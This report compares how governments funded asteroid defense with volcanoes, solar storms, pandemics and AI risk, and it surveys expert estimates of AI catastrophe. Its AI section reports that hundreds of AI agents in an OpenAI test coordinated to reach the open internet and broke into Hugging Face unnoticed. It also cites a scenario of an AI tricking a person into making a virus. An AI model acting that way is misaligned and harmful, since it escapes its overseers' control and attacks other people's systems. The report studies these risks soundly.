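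Debris from an impact on the Moon could have threatened satellites, though not people on the ground. *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Barbee, 2025) cites studies in which the number of tiny particles hitting spacecraft in low orbits could rise up to 1,000-fold for a few days. The paper calls deflection impractical but identifies launch dates between late 2029 and late 2031 for a mission to break up the asteroid with a nuclear device. Neither IAWN nor NASA's planetary defense office had instructions to monitor impacts on the Moon, so no agreed threshold applied.

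The Webb telescope observed the asteroid on 18 and 26 February 2026. On 5 March, NASA (2026) used those observations to rule out a lunar impact. It expects the asteroid to pass 21,200 km above the Moon's surface.

### Who would order a deflection?

No international body has the authority to order a mission. IAWN can warn governments and SMPAG can suggest missions, but governments would have to decide whether to fly them. In the United States, the process in the 2021 protocols ends with recommendations to the president. The protocols put NASA in charge of the response in space and FEMA in charge on the ground, but they don't cover political, social and legal questions, including the unresolved problems of nuclear treaties and liability.

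A country without rockets would depend on other countries to protect it. Governments have not agreed whether those countries would have to act, who would pay, or whether a country on the asteroid's possible path could veto an attempt.

Exercises have tested communication and technical advice more than these questions. NASA (2022) sponsored one in which more than 200 people practised responding to an impact in the continental United States, including White House staff, military commands and local emergency crews from Winston-Salem, North Carolina. *NASA Analysis of Space Mission Options for the 2025 Planetary Defense Conference* describes an exercise for that conference in which specialists rehearsed how SMPAG would assess missions and explain them to decision-makers.

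The 2025 exercise also showed how uncertain the damage can remain. Wheeler, Dotson and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Risk Assessment*, found that only about 51% of the imaginary asteroid's possible impacts would damage populated regions, although the blast would probably cause damage 40 to 110 km away. Leaders might therefore have to approve an expensive mission against an asteroid that could miss Earth, or hit it without hurting anyone.

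Exercises may also have taught people to plan missions too early. Participants have usually started planning when an asteroid reaches level 1 on the Torino scale, as two or three do each year. After 2024 YR4, Borzych judged this premature and recommended changing the exercises accordingly.

False alarms will probably become more common as new telescopes find more asteroids. Specialists told Borzych to expect anything from several level 1 cases a year to one a month. IAWN could also issue more warnings, because its threshold covers objects as small as 10 m, which hit about once every 40 years. If the predictions are accurate, about one in 100 asteroids that reach a 1% chance of impact will hit. If telescopes found every such object well in advance, IAWN would therefore issue about 100 warnings every 40 years, or two or three a year. The real number will be lower because telescopes will miss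 most objects that small, but most of the warnings would be about asteroids that would do little or no damage if they hit.

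## Did other countries, and other rare disasters, get the same treatment?

Other countries and other rare disasters mostly did not follow the same pattern. Britain and Australia faced the same asteroids as the United States and had the same estimates of the risk, but spent very little on searching for them. Very large volcanic eruptions are hundreds of times more likely than comparable impacts, yet governments have invested little in preparing for their global effects. However, the United States spent more than ten times as much on pandemics as on asteroids.

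### Australia gave up a working search

Between the late 1980s and 1996, a team of Australian astronomers led by Duncan Steel found about a third of all newly discovered threatening asteroids. The government withdrew its funding in 1996 and the team broke up. In February 2002 scientists from around the world asked the government to restore the funding, in SpaceNews' *OPEN LETTER to the Australian Federal Government from International Scientists* (2002). They also asked for a larger telescope, which would cost several million dollars to set up and less than $1 million a year to run.

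Australia's science minister, Peter McGauran, dismissed the asteroid search in a television interview as a "fruitless, unnecessary, self-indulgent exercise", according to SpaceDaily. An article in SpaceWar had argued in 2001 that the expected losses justified a search under the government's own guidelines.

Some searching continued in Australia because the United States paid for it. By 2002, it was paying most of the cost of the only professional asteroid-tracking project in the southern hemisphere, at Siding Spring in New South Wales. NASA funded a survey there from 2004 until the money ran out in 2013.

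### Britain asked for advice and took little of it

The British government set up a Task Force on Near Earth Objects in January 2000. The Task Force made 14 recommendations, and the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, responded in February 2001 with a four-point package, according to SpaceNews' *The UK's first government backed Information Centre on Near Earth*. An update from the UK Government (2005) gives the results four years later. These are some of them:

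| Recommendation | Position in January 2005 |
|---|---|
| Build a 3 m search telescope in the southern hemisphere with European partners | No plans to build one |
| Use a 1 m telescope on La Palma only for tracking near-Earth objects | Five nights of observing since 2002, worth £25,000 |
| Send small, cheap spacecraft to several kinds of asteroid | A design study |
| Create an international body for the subject | The government saw no case for a new one |
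| Set up a British centre to coordinate the work and inform the public | An information centre in Leicester |

The government gave the information centre $430,000 over three years, according to Dawn. That was more than ten times the value of the five nights of observing, which helped astronomers track 56 potentially dangerous objects. The government did add a modest programme on two robotic 2 m telescopes. That programme tracked as many objects in five months as the earlier one had in two and a half years.

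No British agency was responsible for protecting Earth from asteroids. The research council that paid for astronomy said a protective survey was outside its remit, so astronomers had to compete for telescope time on scientific merit. The NEOCam telescope lost NASA's competitions for years under similar rules. In the United States, Congress eventually made planetary defense NASA's responsibility by law. Britain's most persistent advocate in Parliament was Lembit Öpik, a grandson of the astronomer Ernst Öpik, but he was an opposition MP with no committee that could instruct an agency. He asked in February 2004 whether Britain was helping to pay for the world's clearing house for asteroid observations, and was told it was not (Hansard, 2004).

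Twenty years later, little had changed. In June 2025 Edward Baker, who leads planetary defence at the UK Space Agency, told MPs that the agency had not directly funded any planetary defence in the past ten years, and that governments had not implemented most of the Task Force's recommendations. His evidence appears in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Asteroids and planetary defence* (2025). Britain does pay into the European Space Agency's wider space safety programme, and it joined the International Asteroid Warning Network in January 2025, a week before the alert about 2024 YR4. Britain's analysts check more than 200 near-Earth objects a month using NASA and ESA data, according to the UK Space Agency's *UK boosts planetary defence capability with IAWN membership* (2025).

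Asteroids are also missing from Britain's national risk register. Officials considered an asteroid scenario between 2019 and 2021 but rejected it. Baker, who was not involved and did not know the details, believed the main reason was its probability, 1 in 200,000. If officials did apply a minimum probability regardless of the harm, they would have excluded even a civilization-ending impact.

### Europe, Russia, Japan and China

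In 2009 the United States was the only country with an active, government-sponsored asteroid search, according to a National Academies report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Asteroid Deflection as a Public Good* (2009). This may be slightly overstated, since Japan had built a telescope facility for asteroid searches by 2002.

Europe had an early chance to lead on asteroid deflection. In 2004 a panel advising ESA recommended Don Quijote, a mission that would visit an asteroid and test a way of moving it. ESA never flew it, and NASA carried out the first such test in 2022. Europe's largest contribution so far is Hera, a mission to inspect the result of that test.

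Chevalier puts Hera's cost at about $398 million over several years. From this she extrapolates that the European Union spends $193 million a year, an estimate she calls generous. She finds that this is about half of what the United States spends per person. Incomes per person and estimates of the value of a statistical life are also about half as high in Europe, so she concludes that the EU and the United States are underspending to a similar degree.

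The European figure is probably too high. Spending $193 million a year would have paid for Hera in about two years, but the project took much longer. Spread over five years, Hera's cost comes to about $80 million a year, or 18 cents per EU resident, compared with 88 cents per American in 2025. Counting ESA's other asteroid work would narrow that gap somewhat. ESA has members outside the EU, and countries can choose whether to join missions like Hera. Britain mostly chose not to, although British scientists work on the mission, often in their own research time.

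Russia's experience suggests that a vivid precedent is not enough to start an asteroid survey if a country lacks the money. Russia had more experience of impacts than any other country. Two of the worst of the twentieth century happened there, at Tunguska in 1908 and in the Sikhote-Alin region in 1947, where fragments dug more than 90 craters up to 27 m wide. Chapman told Congress in 1998 that Russian astronomers and weapons scientists were keen to respond, but that the country was unlikely to start a survey because of its economy.

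Japan has concentrated on asteroid science, and its Hayabusa missions brought samples back to Earth. China's plans are more directly about defense. *Enabling Tomorrow's Planetary Defence and Space Resource Economy* (Soldini, Abell and colleagues, 2026) reports that China launched the sample-return mission Tianwen-2 in 2025, is developing its own warning network, and plans to hit an asteroid, possibly 2015 XF261, in a deflection test in 2028. Chevalier's statement that countries outside the United States and Europe are "not spending meaningfully at all" therefore looks out of date, or at least likely to be so soon. The Chinese missions are real, though Soldini's group had reason to stress foreign competition because it was asking the UK Space Agency for support.

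### One country's search protects everyone

Economists call asteroid defense a public good, because a country benefits from it whether or not it pays. The catalogue of asteroid orbits is public, and deflecting an asteroid protects every country it could have harmed. Each government therefore has a reason to free-ride, leaving the work to another.

The problem is less severe for some public goods than for others. The economist Scott Barrett compares three in Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods*. Limiting climate change depends on the total effort of all countries. Eradicating smallpox required every country to succeed, because one remaining outbreak could have spread the disease again. Stopping an asteroid takes "a single best effort", and Barrett thinks one country would pay for it alone if it had to.

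But Barrett's example is an asteroid that will certainly hit in 25 years and probably cause human extinction. A search is for asteroids that have only a small chance of hitting, so the benefit to any one country is much smaller. NASA's 2003 cost-benefit study allows a rough estimate of that benefit. If a government counts only its own citizens, values each life at the American figure of $7 million, and expects its share of deaths to match its share of the world's population, the United States would receive about 20% of the benefit that NASA calculated for the whole world, and Australia about 1.4%.

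| Search system | Benefit per dollar, world | United States only | Australia only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINEAR, an existing telescope | $181 | $36 | $2.50 |
| New 4 m telescope in Hawaii | $44 | $9 | $0.60 |
| Space telescope near Venus's orbit, with a 4 m telescope in Hawaii | $11 | $2.20 | $0.15 |

On these figures, the United States gains from every system even if it pays the full cost. Australia would gain only from the cheapest, and it has less reason to buy that one when the United States is already paying. This fits what both countries did, but it doesn't show that Australian ministers reasoned this way. McGauran's remark suggests that he thought the search was a waste of money.

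Theory doesn't settle how much free-riding to expect. Econ Focus' *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015) explains that rich countries have the most to lose from an impact and can afford to act alone, so one of them is more likely to do so. But in experiments on goods of this kind by the economists Jack Hirshleifer and Glenn Harrison, free-riding could be even more pronounced than usual, though participants still contributed more than simple theory predicted.

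China's planned deflection test doesn't fit the theory well, because a second country able to deflect asteroids adds little if the first can be trusted to do it. But China may not want to rely on the United States, since no agreement obliges it to protect anyone else. A test also brings prestige and experience in guiding spacecraft.

Relying on one country has drawbacks for the others. The Oxford astronomer Chris Lintott told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the world depends entirely on the United States for an infrared survey from space, and that nobody has replaced the Arecibo radar. ESA is considering an infrared telescope called NEOMIR, but mainly to give a few weeks' warning of small asteroids coming from the direction of the Sun.

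### Very large eruptions

Volcanoes are the best comparison with asteroids. They are natural, and a large enough eruption, like an impact, does much of its damage by blocking sunlight and ruining harvests. The volcano researchers Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani compared the two in *Nature* in 2022. According to the University of Cambridge, ice cores show that a magnitude 7 eruption, ten to a hundred times larger than the January 2022 eruption in Tonga, happens about once every 625 years. That is about a 1 in 6 chance per century, which Mani says is hundreds of times the chance of a 1 km asteroid hitting Earth.

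The last one was Tambora, in Indonesia, in 1815. It killed an estimated 100,000 people locally and cooled the world by about 1°C. The failed harvests that followed led to famine, epidemics and riots. *No Place to Hide*, a review of global catastrophic risks, notes that the eruption also dropped ash over much of South-East Asia.

Mani contrasted the "hundreds of millions of dollars" spent each year on asteroid threats with a severe lack of money and coordination for volcanoes. Her asteroid figure is about right for the United States and Europe together, but high for NASA alone. Eos' *People need to think bigger about volcanic catastrophes* adds that volcanoes have no equivalent of the DART mission, and quotes Cassidy as saying that they get "next to nothing". He was talking about global catastrophes, but many governments, including the American one, do monitor volcanoes that threaten their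 own people.

An eruption and an impact of equal rarity would be a fairer match than the pair Mani chose, because Tambora did not come close to killing a quarter of humanity, as a large impact might. Comparing average deaths per year avoids this problem. If an eruption like Tambora happens every 625 years, its local deaths alone average 160 a year. The world's population is now eight times larger, so the average today could be nearly 1,300. The figure for asteroids was about 1,100 before astronomers searched for them and is now about 100. The two hazards may therefore have looked similar when Congress first took an interest in asteroids. Eruptions now have the higher expected toll, but funding has moved toward asteroids.

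Money for monitoring volcanoes could be well spent. Scientists know the source of only a handful of the 97 large eruptions of the past 60,000 years, and only 27% of eruptions since 1950 had a seismometer nearby. Volcanologists have asked for a dedicated satellite for more than twenty years. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse*, another review of catastrophic risks, cites an estimate that a global monitoring system would cost $370 million a year and return at least ten times that.

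Asteroids did better partly because the search could start with a few million dollars a year, whereas a worldwide volcano network costs about as much each year as all of American planetary defense does now.

Volcano monitoring also never ends, because a quiet volcano can still erupt later. Monitoring lets people evacuate, but it can't stop ash and sulfur from cooling the planet. People would need food reserves to get through the cooling, or a way to prevent or weaken the eruption. Researchers have received EU money to study whether they could make magma less explosive, but nobody has a tested method.

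Volcanologists also lacked early champions. Mani told Eos that her field was not discussing the risk, and that philosophers had written much of the existing work on it. Cassidy told Geographical that colleagues saw the subject as "a bit sensationalist" and that it had hurt some scientists' reputations. Asteroid researchers faced similar ridicule, but Shoemaker, Morrison and Chapman kept working.

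The 2022 article has not brought in much money. In *The Risk of Huge Volcanic Eruptions*, Cassidy and Mani still described a world without coordinated action or large-scale investment. The Global Volcano Risk Alliance, a new charity, reports in *Introducing* that it has raised just over £92,000, some of it in goods and services.

### Solar storms and pandemics

A severe solar storm could damage satellites and power grids. A storm in 1859, known as the Carrington event, disrupted telegraphs around the world, and a smaller one in 1989 cut off power to about six million people in Quebec. In 2012 the physicist Pete Riley put the chance of another Carrington event at about 12% per decade, or a little over 1% a year, though some later estimates are much lower. The US government runs a forecasting centre and dedicated satellites for space weather. The spending is spread across civil, military and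 scientific budgets, so no single total is comparable with NASA's planetary defense budget.

Britain pays for protection against solar storms but does little about asteroids. It planned further investment in Vigil, a European space-weather mission, according to the UK Government's *Government response to the UK Engagement with Space Committee report*. The difference may be because severe solar storms are more likely than major asteroid impacts, and because smaller storms are frequent, so airlines, satellite operators and power companies can use the forecasts.

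Pandemics are even more likely. The influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968 and Covid-19 each killed roughly a million people or more. Four in about 125 years is a chance of about 3% a year. The United States spent over $6.5 billion on pandemic preparedness in a decade and less than a tenth of that on asteroids, according to Scientific American's *Why an Asteroid Strike Is like a Pandemic*, an opinion piece that favoured spending more on asteroids. NASA's budget record supports the asteroid figure.

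Pandemics still got far less money per expected death than asteroids did. Even if four pandemics in 125 years had killed only a million people each, they would average 32,000 deaths a year, about 300 times the current figure for asteroids.

### Which features made the difference?

The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in *The Precipice* (2020) that "no other existential risk is as well handled as that of asteroids or comets". He put the chance of an impact by an object between 1 and 10 km wide at 1 in 6,000 in an average century, but only 1 in 120,000 in the next one, because astronomers have already ruled out impacts by most of those objects. Pandemic preparedness gets more money but hasn't achieved a comparable reduction in risk. However, the asteroid risk was unusually easy to handle, and it was small to begin with. Ord estimated that volcanoes pose about 100 times the existential risk of asteroids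 and comets combined.

The table sets the cases against the features that might explain why governments acted.

| Feature | Asteroids, United States | Asteroids, Britain | Very large eruptions | Severe solar storms | Pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance | 1 in 600,000 (1 km or wider) | Same | 1 in 625 | Up to about 1 in 80 | About 1 in 30 |
| Vivid precedent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
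| Published odds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but far apart | Yes, roughly |
| Cheap first step | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Little opposition | Yes, to a search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not to lockdowns |
| Task that can be finished | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Agency with the job | Yes | Alerts only, since 2024 | For local eruptions | Yes | Yes |
| Public money | About $340 million in 2026 | No direct funding for ten years | Little for global effects | Yes, across several agencies | $6.5 billion in a decade |

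Britain had the precedent, the odds, a cheap first step, little opposition and a task it could finish, but still spent almost nothing. Together, then, those features aren't enough to secure funding. Large eruptions are further evidence that precedent and odds aren't enough. A task doesn't need an end point to get funded, since the United States pays for solar storm forecasts and pandemic preparedness, which never end.

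The clearest difference between the funded cases and the others is that the funded ones had an agency responsible for the hazard. But having such an agency may be a result of political support as much as a cause of funding, because a government that cares about a danger will usually make someone responsible for it. Responsibility also doesn't guarantee much funding. NASA was responsible by law for years after 2005 but had only about $4 million a year for the work.

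Five cases are too few to show which of the seven features mattered, because almost any combination of two or three would fit them. The cases also affect one another. Britain might have built its own telescope if the United States had not already been searching, so we can't infer much from its inaction about what it would have done alone. Cassidy and Mani chose to compare volcanoes with asteroids because the difference in spending was especially large, so volcanoes are not a typical case.

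## Does AI risk have a vivid precedent and agreed numbers?

AI risk lacks the kind of vivid precedent and agreed numbers that asteroid risk had. No AI system has caused a catastrophe on the scale people fear, and individual experts put the chance of one anywhere from under 0.01% to 99.9%. There have been alarming incidents, though. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

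### Analogies and films

In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2023) drew a well-known analogy between the reaction to AI and the film *Don't Look Up*, in which astronomers find a comet heading for Earth and hardly anyone takes them seriously. According to Business Today (2023), he cited a survey in which half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and he complained that people responded with denial and jokes.

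Tegmark's comparison assumes that the danger from AI is real, which skeptics dispute. The film's astronomers have measured an orbit that anyone with a telescope can check, while Tegmark had a survey of opinions. The comparison works better as an illustration of how people treat warnings.

Films about hostile machines have given AI researchers their own giggle factor. Tegmark argued that a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, would be dangerous because of its competence, and would not need to become evil or conscious as it might in a film. Critics still mock the film version. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against basing policy on estimates of extinction risk. In passing, they contrasted preparing for economic disruption with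 "staving off killer robots".

Many people feared AI before any serious incident. In an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, 53% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). This is some evidence against the theory that people neglect disasters they haven't experienced, though telling a pollster about a fear doesn't require acting on it. In the same survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

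### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI disclosed the attack in late July. Hundreds of agents had worked together to reach the open internet, and OpenAI's researchers hadn't known about the attack while they were running the test, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Other AI companies soon disclosed similar incidents. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with tools like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, another leading AI company, but the tools' safety limits interfered, so it used a model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead, according to Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*.

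Like the Chelyabinsk explosion, the attack was far smaller than the disasters people worry about. But astronomers can relate a 20 m asteroid to a 1 km one, because they know roughly how impact rates fall with size and how damage grows with energy. Nobody knows the equivalent relationships for AI incidents, so one break-in isn't enough to estimate how often worse ones will happen.

The attack was also more informative than Chelyabinsk because astronomers already knew that asteroids hit Earth, but people had disagreed about whether AI agents would break into other computers and coordinate without anyone telling them to.

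If it was a focusing event, we would expect officials to have done things afterward that they weren't already doing. The table lists some official steps from before and after it, as reported in Dima's *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (2026), Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* and Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026).

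| Date | Official step | Link to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | EU adopts its AI Act, with some powers due to take effect in August 2026 | None |
| 12 June 2026 | US government suspends foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models | None, a month too early |
| Around the start of September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a bill to pause advanced AI development | Possible |
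| By 17 September | Senators from both parties question OpenAI about the attack | Direct |
| September | European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen invites leading AI companies to talks on the pace of development | She cited developers' own warnings |
| 19 September | President Trump says he intends to create an AI force | Unclear |

Of these steps, only the senators' questions clearly resulted from the attack. The government was already willing to restrict a company's models in June, and Anthropic's Mythos model had already caused alarm about AI hacking.

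Most of the later steps also have a competing explanation. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems act as people intend, then put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Scripps News describes politicians reacting with alarm to the resignation, not to the attack seven weeks earlier. But Sanders and Casar had announced their bill before Coxon resigned, so his resignation can't be the whole explanation. The attack may have made his warning more believable, much as the comet that hit Jupiter in 1994 probably helped George Brown's committee ask for more.

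Polls don't separate the two causes either. Dima reports that in polling on 13–15 September, after both events, more than half of adults in each of six Western countries saw at least a moderate risk that AI would "destroy humanity". In the United States, the share was close to two-thirds. That is higher than the 53% of October 2025, but the difference may come from the wording, because it's easier to agree that a risk is "moderate" than that the outcome is likely.

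Worse incidents may follow. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster (a person with an unusually good forecasting record) gave 70%, and members of the public gave 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035. Some forecasters expected warning events like this to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The asteroid record is only weak evidence for this, since the White House had settled its large budget request for 2014 before the Chelyabinsk meteor.

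### What experts estimate

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It invited 19,874 people who had published in six leading conferences and journals. About 10% replied, and the group analysed 1,580 responses, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The group asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%.

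*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the previous survey, in 2023, had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the same question. The doubling of the median probably exaggerates the change. People tend to answer in round numbers, and across three versions of the question, only 51% of researchers in the later survey gave 10% or more. If a few dozen of those researchers had answered 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%.

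The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered a different event, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute gave the panel two scenarios for 2030, one with slow progress, where AI is a capable assistant, and one with rapid progress, where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Rose Hadshar describes a tournament the institute ran in 2022, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks tried to persuade one another.

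| Year | Who answered | Event | Median | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Superforecasters | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | A quarter gave 1% or more |
| 2022 | AI experts | Same | 3% | Middle half between 0.25% and 12% |
| 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline | 5% | Mean 16.2% |
| 2024 | AI researchers | Same | 10% | Mean 18.3%; about a quarter gave 25% or more |
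| 2026 | Experts, assuming slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% | 0.08% by 2030 |
| 2026 | Experts, assuming rapid progress | Same | 10% | 1% by 2030 |

Individual estimates vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists probabilities of "doom" from under 0.01% (AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), and notes that people define the term differently. Estimates also differ in their time limits and conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who gave about 50% with no deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

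The answer also depends on who is asked. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience's average answer to a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question was 50.5% before the discussion began. By contrast, Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. The two results are compatible, since someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about fake videos.

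Agreement doesn't make an estimate reliable either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 chatbot-style AI models to the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10%, and 90% of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. But developers train such models on much of the same human writing, so the answers aren't independent judgements.

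### How these estimates differ from impact rates

Astronomers can check impact rates against several kinds of records, but AI catastrophes have no comparable record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the proposed substitutes, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, don't help estimate how likely people are to build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

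Researchers also have no settled account of how AI would cause the harm, as they do for large asteroid impacts. One proposed route is an engineered virus. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Scripps News that a superintelligent system might trick a person into making one. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, replied that making one takes so many exact steps that the attempt would more likely fail. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove.

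Those who worry about AI can answer that people can expect to lose to a stronger opponent without knowing how it will win. That may be true, but it doesn't provide a probability. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% risk within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

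The danger from AI also depends on what people do. An asteroid's path stays the same whether or not Congress funds a telescope, so astronomers can calculate the risk if nobody acts and how much a deflection mission would reduce it. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that this doesn't work for AI, because without human action there would be no AI. Companies also try to make their systems controllable because customers want products that follow instructions, so it's unclear what "no precautions" would mean.

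This makes a percentage alone hard to interpret. Someone who expects governments to step in may give a low estimate, which an official could then read as a reason not to step in. Williams avoided the problem by stating the condition behind his estimate, and the Forecasting Research Institute partly avoided it by specifying how fast AI would progress.

### Can the estimates guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI risk lacks a vivid precedent and agreed numbers. They start from the principle that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a model of how things work, or a good forecasting record. They argue that AI extinction has no comparable past cases and no reliable model. They treat asteroids as an exception, because researchers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts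 and use nuclear test data to estimate how large an impact must be to darken the sky.

They also argue that a good forecasting record doesn't help much with rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, showing reliably that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

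The problem need not be as bad as those numbers suggest, because small probabilities can be tested across many forecasts. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 1,000 unrelated events, about ten should happen, and if none does, the forecasts were almost certainly too high. Forecasts of extinction by AI are harder to test because there aren't a thousand similar past events, so people who forecast elections or wars well may not be as accurate about AI.

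Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophes may be more likely to take up forecasting. They conclude that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and should reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the danger.

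The contrast with asteroids is fair for impact rates but less so for deaths, because the 1 in 20,000 figure also depended on guesses about how society would cope. Still, asteroid researchers had a firm limit on how often such an impact could happen, and AI forecasters have no equivalent.

A common reply is that even low estimates put the risk from AI far above the risk from asteroids. The most reassuring of the institute's 2026 medians is a 0.08% chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2030. With 8.3 billion people alive, that comes to about 660,000 expected deaths over four and a half years, or roughly 150,000 a year, compared with about 100 a year from asteroids. The forecast would have to be about 1,500 times too high for the two risks to be equal.

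Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the arithmetic and say that an error of that size is possible. In their example, one forecaster gives 1% and another gives one in a million, and they see no way to tell who is right. Chevalier also notes that the yearly odds of a catastrophic impact fall within the range that individual experts have given for AI extinction, so the lowest estimates for AI are no higher than those for asteroids. The reply therefore works only against people who give the surveys at least a little weight.

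Another reply is that Congress didn't wait for precise odds. The House science committee asked for its two workshops in 1990 on grounds of prudence alone. That request is a good precedent for paying to study AI risk on the same basis, and Narayanan and Kapoor would probably not object to workshops of that kind. It is a weaker precedent for restricting AI development, because the workshops cost little and required nothing of private companies.

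Aryeh Englander made what may be the best objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in a comment at AI Snake Oil. He argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse. He agreed that policies should be worthwhile if the risk is negligible, but asked whether they shouldn't also be worthwhile if it is high. The essay puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That is a reasonable rule for most laws, but following it here means accepting the risk while waiting for evidence.

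Officials may not base spending on risk estimates, even agreed ones. Chevalier asks how the public could judge whether a government is spending enough on a danger whose probability is subjective. In September 2025, she observed that Congress and the president had maintained planetary defense spending while cutting spending on AI risk.

### What people can measure now

Researchers can test what AI systems can do and forecast results that others can check. Narayanan and Kapoor favour this but warn that the tests can be narrow. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people gave a combined 96% chance that AI would match human intelligence before 2040. The question defined human intelligence as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought exam results were weak evidence of whether AI could replace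 workers.

The wording of a survey question can greatly change researchers' forecasts about AI. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave an even chance by 2098. The two questions sound almost the same, so the 56-year gap is a reason to be careful with the extinction estimates from the same survey.

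Incident counts have different problems. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022, but the total includes crimes that didn't involve AI. The security firm Netskope found that 924 of every 10,000 security alerts involved data leaving company systems in ways that broke the rules, and that the number was rising with the use of AI agents, Information Age reports. A rising count can mean that the agents are behaving worse, or just that companies are using more of them. Some incidents also go unnoticed. OpenAI, for example, did not at first notice the attack on Hugging Face. Astronomers can use repeat sightings to estimate how many asteroids they have missed, but a list of disclosed incidents provides no similar way to estimate how many are missing.

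Neither tests nor incident counts show how a much more capable system would behave, or whether people could still stop it. But they can show which forecasters deserve more trust on related questions. For example, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the FBI's figure for 2031 to be $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid.

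## Does AI risk have cheap remedies that few oppose?

AI risk has cheap remedies that few people oppose, but most of them are ways of studying the danger. Governments can pay for tests, investigations and safety research without asking much of AI companies. Requiring audits is harder because the companies would bear the cost. Slowing development is harder still, because companies would lose income and governments fear that rival countries would overtake them.

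### Who bears the cost

The table lists the main proposals, roughly from the least to the most costly for AI companies.

| Remedy | Who pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by public institutes | Taxpayers | Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release |
| Investigating incidents | Mostly taxpayers | A £40 million British unit for incidents involving rogue AI agents |
| Safety research | Taxpayers and AI companies | The Alignment Project, an international fund of over £27 million |
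| Licensed auditors | AI companies | A draft US bill |
| Tax on AI chips | Companies that buy the chips | A suggestion by the economist Charles Jones |
| Slowing or restricting development | AI companies, their investors and customers | US restrictions on two Anthropic models in June 2026 |

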